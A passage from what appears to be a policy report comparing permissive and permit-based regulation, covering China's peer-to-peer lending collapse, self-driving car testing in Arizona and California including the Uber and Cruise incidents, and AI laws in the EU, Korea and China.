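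By the end of 2018, the policy had changed from registering platforms to winding them down. A draft scheme that leaked in April 2019 would have required national platforms to have 500 million yuan of capital and regional platforms 50 million. Platforms that applied for other lending licences rarely got them. Sixteen provinces announced complete bans between October 2019 and June 2020, and the last platforms closed in November 2020.

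The head of the banking regulator said in August 2020 that lenders had not recovered 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion). That is between half and three-quarters of the loans outstanding at one time in 2018, which estimates put at 1.0 to 1.5 trillion yuan, though some of the loss came from earlier failures. Outstanding loans are a better comparison than annual lending because a typical loan lasted four or five months, so the same savings could be lent two or three times a year. By February 2021 police had recovered more than 80 billion yuan in assets. The criminal cases continue. In 2026 the authorities arrested the controlling shareholder of a biotechnology company over the collapse of an online lender nearly ten years earlier, according to Caixin Global's *P2P Meltdown*.

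### What the regulator learned, and why the correction was fatal

An official in Wenzhou told Chen, Deakin and colleagues that even in 2015 the national banking regulator knew little about what the platforms did. A later editorial in the Chinese financial press claimed that many people had known since 2012 that platforms were illegally taking deposits. Both accounts may be true, because platforms had no duty to report to a regulator and no agency had the job of collecting what others knew. A duty to report would have given officials several more years to see the problem.

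Ezubao's collapse prompted the binding rules about nine years after the first platforms opened, when several thousand were operating. The government eventually concluded that every financial business needs a licence, so regulators did learn, but mostly from failures that cost lenders money.

The correction removed the guarantee that had attracted most lenders, and did so while platforms still owed money under existing promises. It also gave borrowers a reason to stop paying, since a platform that was about to close might never sue them. The registration deadline then caused lenders to leave at once, which could ruin even an honest platform if it relied on new money. Chen, Deakin and colleagues argue that officials had little choice but to close the industry, because separating the sound platforms from the frauds would have taken too long. This is the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, since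 millions of people had savings in the business by the time the regulator understood it.

An earlier, slower correction might have saved more of the industry. For example, officials could have stopped platforms from issuing new guarantees and let the old loans run off before any registration deadline. Nobody tried this, so it is hard to know how many platforms were sound enough to survive it.

### The missing entry check

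By the end of 2015, before the binding rules, 31% of all platforms ever opened had closed, so the later crackdown cannot explain all the failures. A check on founders, capital and business plans would probably have kept out some of the weakest firms. Chen, Hu and Zhang found that platforms with twice as much registered capital had about 10% lower odds of collapse in a given year.

But a capital requirement would have been a poor defence against fraud. Among the platforms that collapsed, those with more registered capital were more likely to have involved fraud. A swindler can put up money to look respectable, and registered capital included sums that the owners had only promised to pay.

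Huang makes a better argument for entry barriers, based on the number of firms. In Huang's model, each additional platform increases the pressure on the others to offer guarantees and makes it harder for the regulator to watch any of them. Huang therefore recommends limiting entry if a government can't quickly improve its supervision. Beijing alone had more than 750 platforms, and a local office with general financial duties could hardly inspect them all.

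No study can directly measure what an entry check would have achieved, because no Chinese platform faced one during the boom. The evidence on supervision is stronger because researchers can compare platforms that local officials watched closely with those they watched less closely.

### The effect of supervision

Chen, Hu and Zhang measured supervision by the driving distance from each platform to its local regulator, since officials can visit nearby firms more easily. Their data cover 5,984 platforms from 2007 to 2019. Platforms farther away were more likely to collapse, and among those that collapsed, the more distant ones were more likely to have involved fraud.

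Dishonest founders may have chosen offices far from the government. To test this, the researchers used the Hangzhou government's move to a new building in October 2016, which changed its distance from platforms without any decision by them. Platforms left farther away became more likely to collapse from the second year onwards. Those that ended up closer showed no such increase, so general trouble in Hangzhou is an unlikely explanation. Collapses also became less common after new subway stations within a kilometre of platforms' offices made visits easier. The effect of distance fell by about half after the 2016 rules made local offices responsible for every platform in their area.

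The paper's abstract greatly overstates the size of the effect. The main regression implies that doubling the distance raised the yearly risk of collapse by less than one percentage point, from an average of about 27%. That effect is small, but the regression compares light supervision with slightly lighter supervision, so it provides little evidence about what regular audits would have done.

He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with investors' money shortly before major political events, and that failures rose afterwards. This also suggests that enforcement mattered, since owners presumably expected a harsher response to absconding when the authorities most wanted calm.

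### The effect of implied state backing

Many lenders believed the government would rescue them. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Government Affiliation and Peer-To-Peer Lending Platforms in China*, tested whether this belief affected where people put their money. They identified eleven platforms that falsely claimed a connection to China National Nuclear Corporation, a large state-owned company. Before the company denied any connection in February 2018, these platforms attracted about three times as many investors as similar ones. Most of this advantage disappeared within three weeks of the denial.

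Platforms that really had state shareholders failed much less often than others. By February 2018, 12% of them had closed, compared with 66% of the rest. State-owned companies may have chosen better partners, or rescued the platforms they had invested in. State ownership was not the direct cause of most failures, because only 130 of the 4,210 platforms in the sample had it.

Implied backing did harm by making lenders less careful. This is consistent with the smaller outflow from the largest platforms in 2018, which Li, Li and Chang attribute to investors' belief that the government would not let such large platforms fail. Bank custody of customers' money and third-party guarantees made no measurable difference during the run. Size offered less protection than investors hoped. Tuandai, the fifteenth-largest platform, collapsed in March 2019 owing 14.5 billion yuan to 222,000 lenders.

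The evidence is therefore strongest for weak supervision as a cause. Open entry made that weakness worse by increasing the number of firms to supervise, and implied backing increased the amount of money at risk. Because the three occurred together, one industry in one country cannot show how much harm the permissive default would have done with competent supervision.

Fraud also differs from an accident during a test, because a fraudster intends the loss and hides the evidence, while a developer testing a product normally wants to find its faults. Estimates of the share of closures that involved fraud range from about 26% to 40%. The rest include platforms that guaranteed loans they could not afford to cover, which are a closer parallel to a firm that misjudges a new technology.

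### Authorisation in the UK and registration in Korea

The UK never left entry completely open. Before April 2014 a platform needed a consumer credit licence, which involved a basic fitness test but no continuing supervision. Since then it has needed authorisation from the FCA, which then supervises it.

The UK's capital requirement was very low. In an FCA example that Chen, Deakin and colleagues cite, a platform with £3 billion of loans needed £1.9 million in capital, or about six pence for every £100 lent. The rules on customers' money and continuing supervision probably protected lenders more than the capital did.

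The UK industry grew under authorisation, with lending rising from $2.1 billion in 2014 to $6.4 billion in 2018, by Huang's figures. Lenders still lost money. In a thesis, Li links some of the losses to a tax-free savings account for these loans, because its announcement attracted riskier borrowers. Jiang and colleagues cite an industry report that three of about 200 US platforms had closed by early 2018, when more than 60% of China's had closed.

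These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the countries differed in more than whether platforms needed prior approval. A few platforms dominated the British and American markets, and more of the lenders there were institutions. American platforms could also check a credit score for 89% of adults, compared with about a third in China in 2014.

Korea is a closer comparison for the late stage of the Chinese case, because it also had to bring an existing industry under control. It made registration compulsory from August 2020 and gave existing platforms a year to comply. Platforms that qualified continued to lend, whereas in China the requirements had changed while platforms were trying to meet them.

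## Self-driving car tests in Arizona and California

Self-driving cars come closer to having the comparison group that Chinese lending lacked. Arizona let companies test them on public roads without a permit while California required one, and some companies tested in both states. This case is also the most similar to frontier AI of those in this report, because developers train much of the software on data, cannot predict all its mistakes, and test it around people who never agreed to take part.

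The federal government left this choice to the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, but by late 2019 it had none for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety reports but did not evaluate them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that only 16 developers had submitted reports, while California alone had approved 62 testing permits.

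### Uber's move to Arizona

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order in August 2015 that told state agencies to support companies testing self-driving cars. A licensed person authorised by the company had to monitor each car, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. Companies did not have to apply for anything.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its first testing rules in 2014. To get a permit, a company must train its operators, have them actively monitor the car, and test under controlled conditions before using public roads. It may not charge passengers. Under the original rules, it also had to report collisions and, once a year, disengagements, when the operator takes over or the system hands back control. Since April 2018 the DMV has offered two further permits, one for testing with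 nobody inside and one for deployment to the public.

In December 2016 Uber started running self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because an employee supervised every car. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) welcomed the company and said that "nothing in state law prevents testing autonomous vehicles", which describes a negative list. By early 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, next to Phoenix.

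### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it could not predict Herzberg's path.
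- At 1.2 seconds, it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at this point, partly to avoid braking for false alarms.
- At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had not allowed it to brake hard if braking could only soften a crash.
- At 0.02 seconds, the operator started to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Herzberg had crossed illegally, possibly because drugs had impaired her, and that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed to the crash.

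Uber had removed several safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so Uber knew about the problem before the crash.

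### Whether a permit would have prevented it

The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It recommended that the state require developers to submit an application explaining how they would handle crash risks and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review the application before testing began.

California's permit was less demanding than this. Uber had obtained one in 2017 and was testing in San Francisco as well as Tempe when Herzberg died. California required trained operators who watched the road, but Uber already required this in Arizona and gave its operators at least three weeks of training. So a permit like California's would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash unless an official had asked what would happen when an operator stopped watching.

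In July 2018, Pennsylvania began asking developers how they would deal with operator inattention. Above 25 mph, the state expects either a second operator or extra training for a single one. But officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced this guidance, so they included the right question only after someone had died. This illustrates the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new.

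Pennsylvania's permit was also voluntary. All six companies testing in the state applied anyway because they valued the state's endorsement, and officials required each company to supply more information before approving its application. Endorsement had similar value for firms in the UK sandbox. A voluntary review is less useful against a company that wants to avoid scrutiny, as Uber did in 2016.

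### Arizona's response

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. A week later Ducey ordered the transport department to suspend Uber's testing in Arizona, and in October 2018 he set up a research institute to study automated driving. But the state did not change its rules on testing with an operator, so in November 2019 another company could still test there exactly as Uber had. Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, told the Arizona Daily Star that the state had not been wrong to allow the tests.

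Uber changed more than Arizona did. When it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention live, kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and limited speed to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

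In 2021 the legislature made most of Ducey's orders permanent. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, a company still doesn't have to file anything if a licensed driver is in the car. To run a car without a driver, it must give the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that the car meets federal standards, can obey traffic law and will reach a safe condition if its system fails. No official has to approve the statement, so this is a reporting requirement.

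The law also limits how the state can intervene. Under Arizona Revised Statutes' *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), the transport department can notify a company that it intends to suspend a car's registration if it has evidence that the car is in unsafe condition and endangers people. The company can reply with a certificate explaining how it has fixed the problem. The department can suspend the registration only if the certificate is late or untrue, and must lift the suspension when it receives a proper one. The state could probably no longer act against a company as quickly as it did against Uber. This is a weakness in a permissive system, which depends on stopping a harmful test soon after it goes wrong.

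### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a California deployment permit. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission, which separately regulates paid rides, let it operate around the clock throughout San Francisco. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency vehicles and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. Either step seemed too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily (California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026)).

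On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7 mph, causing serious injuries. An engineering firm that Cruise hired found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over.

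Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

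Cruise later published a review by a law firm it had hired. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud in those meetings. The lawyers found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered in three meetings, and that the evidence did not show an intent to deceive.

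Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company did not correct the omission in a later report, although it had given the agency the full video. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge and agreed to pay $500,000. The charge arose from a federal duty to report crashes, which also applies in Arizona.

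Under the permit, the DMV could end Cruise's driverless service in a day, without waiting for the company to certify a fix. It could also suspend the permit if the company withheld safety information, which is not a ground for suspension under Arizona's enforcement law. After the suspension, Cruise paused its driving nationwide. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

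But the permit did not prevent the collision, and the DMV's review had not found the fault in how the car responded to it. The permit also did not ensure that Cruise was candid. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, compared with Arizona's eight for Uber, mainly because the DMV initially lacked the facts. A power to stop tests quickly is much less useful if the regulator depends on the developer to explain what went wrong.

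### Why disengagement counts mislead

California's disengagement reports count how often a human takes over from a self-driving car. The count depends partly on how well the car drives, but also on the operator, the route and the company's own rules. For example, one company might tell operators to take over whenever they feel uneasy and record 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, while another tells them to wait until a crash looks likely and records 10. The second company's record looks ten times better, but its test may be more dangerous. The NTSB cites this criticism, which the researchers Koopman and Osyk made in 2019, and notes that a developer can also improve its count by making the software slower to hand over control.

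The Tempe crash would have looked harmless in such a report. An operator who is watching television does not take over, so inattention lowers the number of disengagements. The operator did disengage the system by turning the wheel late, but this would have counted the same as a precautionary takeover on an empty street. The Cruise collision would not have appeared in the reports, because they covered cars under testing permits and Cruise was operating under a deployment permit.

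California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report total miles, cases where a car gets stuck in traffic, and system failures, including those where a test driver had to take over. They must also report hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Most of this is an improvement, but the braking count could create a bad incentive of its own. Uber's software waited a second before responding to an emergency, partly to avoid unnecessary braking. A company that wants a low count might make a similar choice.

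### Miles, crashes and time to market

The available figures do not show that either state's rules produced safer cars.

| | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 13 cleared by the state | 36 with permits to test with a driver, 6 to test without one |
| Test miles, December 2024 to November 2025 | No equivalent state figure | More than 9 million |
| Waymo's driverless miles, to June 2026 | 92 million | 150 million |
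| Crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021 | 435 | 1,352 |
| Waymo's crash rate as a share of the human rate | Phoenix: 24% | San Francisco: 65%; Los Angeles: 29% |
| First paid driverless rides open to the public | October 2020 | June 2022 |

The Arizona company count comes from the Goldwater Institute, which favours the state's approach. The count probably omits some companies, since those that use a driver do not have to file anything. The mileage is from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

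These figures can't show whether testing was more dangerous in California, the permit state. Dividing the crashes by Waymo's miles gives about 9 per million miles there and 5 in Arizona, but the crashes involve every company, including those testing with drivers, while the miles are Waymo's alone. Most of the crashes were minor. Nationwide, companies have reported 218 crashes with injuries since 2021, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Many of the rest were other drivers' fault. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded before the Tempe crash, another vehicle had hit the test car.

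Comparing one company's cars with human drivers on the same roads is more informative. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, makes this comparison over about 50 million driverless miles and is the source of the city figures in the table. The result for Los Angeles was much closer to Phoenix's than to San Francisco's, although the two Californian cities have the same state rules. Streets and traffic therefore seem to matter more than the permit, at least for Waymo.

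Deaths are too rare to settle the question. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one for every 80 million miles driven. Uber's cars had completed the Tempe test loop about 50,000 times, some 560,000 miles, before Herzberg's death. Even with no deaths over that distance, Uber could have ruled out only a death rate above one per 190,000 miles, which is more than 400 times the national average.

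Driverless rides reached the market sooner in Arizona, the permissive state, than in California. By March 2018, Waymo was testing in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel (Randazzo, 2018, *Gov. Ducey*), a month before California's rules allowed it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In San Francisco, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 and Waymo in August 2023. Arizona was therefore 20 months ahead of California for the industry and nearly three years ahead for Waymo.

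California's rules probably caused only part of this delay. Waymo had a permit for driverless tests there by January 2019 but had not used it by that November. San Francisco is also harder to drive in than the Phoenix suburbs. California has since overtaken Arizona in driverless miles, so the permit requirement did not keep the industry out of a large market.

Trucks are a clearer example of rules delaying tests. Uber had announced a pilot of self-driving cargo trucks in Arizona by March 2018, according to Smart Cities Dive, whereas California banned automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. California's new rules require 500,000 test miles with a driver before driverless truck tests, but only 100,000 of those miles have to be in the state. A company can drive the rest in a state such as Arizona, so California's approval will rely partly on evidence from more permissive places.

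### The rules and the safety record in 2026

California's April 2026 rules also try to fix the problem the DMV had with Cruise by letting the agency limit a company's fleet, area, speed or hours without suspending the whole permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for the safety case, the developer's organised argument that its vehicle is safe. A company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before removing the driver. This is a modest requirement, as Uber had driven more than ten times that distance on its Tempe loop alone.

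The DMV also needed better information about cars that stop and block the road. San Francisco's transport authority had warned about this in January 2023, but the DMV still learned of such cases mainly from social media and the news. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

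On paper, Arizona enforces ordinary traffic law against driverless cars more strictly than California does. Police in Arizona can ticket the company behind a driverless car, whereas police in California issue a "notice of noncompliance" that has no specified penalty.

Waymo's overall record is now very good. Over 270 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries (about three instead of 58). Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Waymo is also the company that survived, so its record is little evidence of how safe Uber's or Cruise's tests were.

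Averages can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had reported no collisions in its recall filing. A developer can update every car within days, but the update prevents harm only if it corrects the fault, and federal officials began checking whether this one did nearly a year after the recall.

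## AI laws in the EU, Korea and China

The European Union, Korea and China all let developers train a frontier model and test it internally without permission. China requires a review before public launch, while the EU and Korea let developers release a model without one but put safety duties on the largest models. The table shows the rules for a general-purpose model as of December 2026.

| Stage | EU | Korea | China |
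|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No permission, but notice to the Commission above a compute threshold | No permission | No permission |
| Internal testing | No permission | No permission | No permission |
| Testing with the public | No permission for a general chatbot; approval for tests of high-risk uses | No permission under the AI law, though older laws may require it | Review first if the service is open to the public |
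| Release | No permission, but safety duties above the threshold | No permission, but safety duties above a higher threshold | Security assessment and filing first |

### The EU's list of prohibited practices

Most of the EU's 2024 AI Act works as a negative list with duties attached. The original eight bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover practices such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring people by their social behaviour, scraping photographs to build face-recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work.

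In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

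A company breaks the new bans if it sells a system designed to produce such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from an ordinary system that lacks adequate safeguards. The bans therefore in effect require developers of general image models to install safeguards. The developer first judges whether they are adequate, and the regulator checks afterwards.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that developers may still build the technical ability to generate or alter images. It also accepts that testers may need to try to produce child abuse material to check whether a system's safeguards work, if national law gives them a defence. Without this exception, the ban could prevent the tests that show whether a company complies with it.

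The act addresses dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or attacking computer networks, through duties on providers of large models rather than through any of its ten bans.

### The exemption for research and development

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service (Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024). This exemption covers training and internal evaluation but not tests in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. The 2026 amendments did not change either exemption.

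How the act applies to internal use is less clear. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of an AI system in the EU for its intended purpose, so the act may apply to a European company that uses its own system in its daily work. But the duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market, so the act largely does not apply to an American developer that keeps a powerful model in-house.

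### Notification and safety duties for large models

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, a section of the act's preamble published online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes a lot of planning and that developers reserve computing power in advance. They therefore usually know beforehand how much computing they will use, and the Commission can learn about a model before its training ends. A developer that doesn't plan to sell the model in the EU can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

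Notification doesn't delay training, because there is no waiting period and the developer doesn't need a reply. The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has extra duties but may still release the model. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and the developer can ask for a reassessment six months later.

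The extra duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the evaluations must take place before the first release and include adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer's own staff may run the evaluations.

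The EU requires tests before release but does not require anyone outside the company to approve the results. This serves part of the purpose of prior review, because the developer has to look for faults before the public encounters them. But the regulator must still rely on the company's account, as California did after the Cruise collision.

According to the schedule in *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model developers took effect a year later. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The 2026 amendments did not change the duties.

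### Testing high-risk systems on real people

The act is stricter about AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. Most companies will eventually assess even these systems themselves before selling them, though some will need an outside body's approval. But a company must ask for permission before testing an unfinished high-risk system in real-world conditions.

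The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* sets out the procedure. The company sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law doesn't recognise tacit approval. After 30 days without an answer, the same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. The company must also register the test and finish it within six months, or twelve if it gives notice of an extension. Participants must normally give informed consent.

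Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses. The amendments extended it to AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. For cars, aircraft and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests. A state that allows them must adopt a framework under which the company and the authority agree on a plan. Article 60's 30-day rule does not carry over, so a company could not test a self-driving car merely because the authority had not responded.

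The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, but the amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those requirements take effect, a company has little reason to apply for a test under Article 60, because it can put the same system on the market without meeting them.

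The delay also rewards companies that release a system early, possibly with less testing. A system released before the deadline stays exempt from the requirements unless the company significantly changes its design afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A frontier developer needs Article 60 of the EU AI Act only if it builds its model into a product with a high-risk use. It could not call a free public trial of a general chatbot just a test, because supplying a model free of charge can count as placing it on the market under the act.

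### Sandboxes under Article 57

Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, though several states may share one. Few were ready for the original date. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing from April (Marcelin, 2026), uses an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running. Five states were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do, which leaves one of the 27 members unaccounted for. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems.

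Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company in a sandbox agrees with the authority on a plan for developing and testing its system (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The company remains liable for damage to others, and the authority can stop the test if a serious risk cannot be reduced.

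Critics object that this waives very little. The high-risk requirements apply only once a system is on the market, and sandbox tests take place before that, so there are few breaches to excuse. A British firm in the FCA's sandbox could do business that would otherwise have been illegal, whereas a company in an EU sandbox mostly gets advice. Companies can, however, reuse personal data inside an EU sandbox to develop certain systems in the public interest, an exemption similar to those Korean robot developers needed for street video.

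Completing a sandbox test doesn't give a presumption of conformity either. Companies get this presumption by following certain official standards, and authorities then assume a product complies unless they find otherwise. Authorities must take a sandbox's exit report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent, but they can still reject the product. A small company might spend months in a sandbox and then face much the same assessment as a competitor that skipped it.

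Ahern (2025), who made the August 2025 count, names three main challenges for sandboxes in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*: the authorities' capacity, their coordination, and attractiveness to companies. Marcelin adds that companies may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. The European Commission's draft sandbox rules aim for common interpretation and mutual recognition of results, which would reduce this problem.

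The amendments also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, open an EU-wide sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. That makes it the most relevant sandbox for frontier developers, although smaller companies would get priority.

Article 57 gives regulators a better way to learn from sandboxes than the UK and Korean schemes do, because national authorities must report every year on results, incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. These publications could become a regular public record of sandbox accidents, which neither of the older schemes has produced. Reports on individual systems stay private unless the company and the authority both agree to publish them. Spain's authority has already used its first tests to write guidelines, published in December 2025.

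Useful lessons from sandboxes still have to reach the people who write the rules. The CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), which summarises the views of regulators, researchers and practitioners, warns that sandboxes may do no more than help individual companies comply. Its contributors want authorities to record failures as well as successes, and to check whether overlapping laws work together when a company applies them to a real product. They also think that sandbox evidence should not automatically justify weaker safeguards. Korea's electric-scooter reform illustrates this danger, because it dropped the licence requirement that had applied during the trial.

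### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it sets transparency duties for generative and "high-impact" AI, broader governance duties for high-impact AI in sensitive fields, and safety duties for frontier models.

The safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that this is the cumulative total for training. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed and reveal little about the model. Above the threshold, an operator may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect its users and report to the science ministry. If the system also has a high-impact use, the duties for high-impact AI apply as well.

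Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have extra duties in the EU but none of these in Korea. Any compute threshold also covers less over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computation, so a very capable model could stay below Korea's threshold.

Korea permits frontier AI development by default but imposes a duty to report. Developers don't need the ministry's approval to train, test or release a frontier model. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance before launch, but the companies do this themselves. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that Korean officials described the safety duties as a world first, although the EU's duties for large models had already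 applied for more than five months.

Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has postponed fines for at least the first year, according to Park (2026) on the news site KoreaTechDesk. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 15,000 times as much.

Observers disagree about how much the delay weakens the law. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. But IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes ministry documents that give the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". AlgeriaTech News notes that the ministry can still order corrections and suspend a dangerous service. However, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive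 AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the grace period also covers fact-finding investigations. If the ministry rarely investigates, it will seldom know when to use these powers.

The act also leaves Korea's older approval laws in place. A developer can offer a chatbot to the Korean public without a permit, but a bank still needs a sandbox exemption to connect the same model to its internal network. For many uses in finance, medicine and transport, such exemptions matter more to a company than the new act does.

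### China's filing rule

China's main control applies when a company opens a service to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for services that can influence public opinion. In practice, these include nearly every public chatbot. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption.

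For chatbots, the filing is in practice a licence, because officials test the model first and the company waits for the result before opening the service. The word "filing" suggests a duty to report, which is how it works under the older rule for recommendation algorithms that the measures refer to. Under that rule, a company files within ten working days after its service starts.

The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and that the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 105 applications built on models that had already passed had gone through a simpler registration with local offices by the end of 2024. Approval is routine enough for hundreds of companies to get it, but the count doesn't include those that failed or gave up.

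Applicants typically wait several months. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and let invited users try it, but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, about two weeks after the measures took effect. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported on a company in Hangzhou that failed its first review, got no clear explanation, and needed months to pass.

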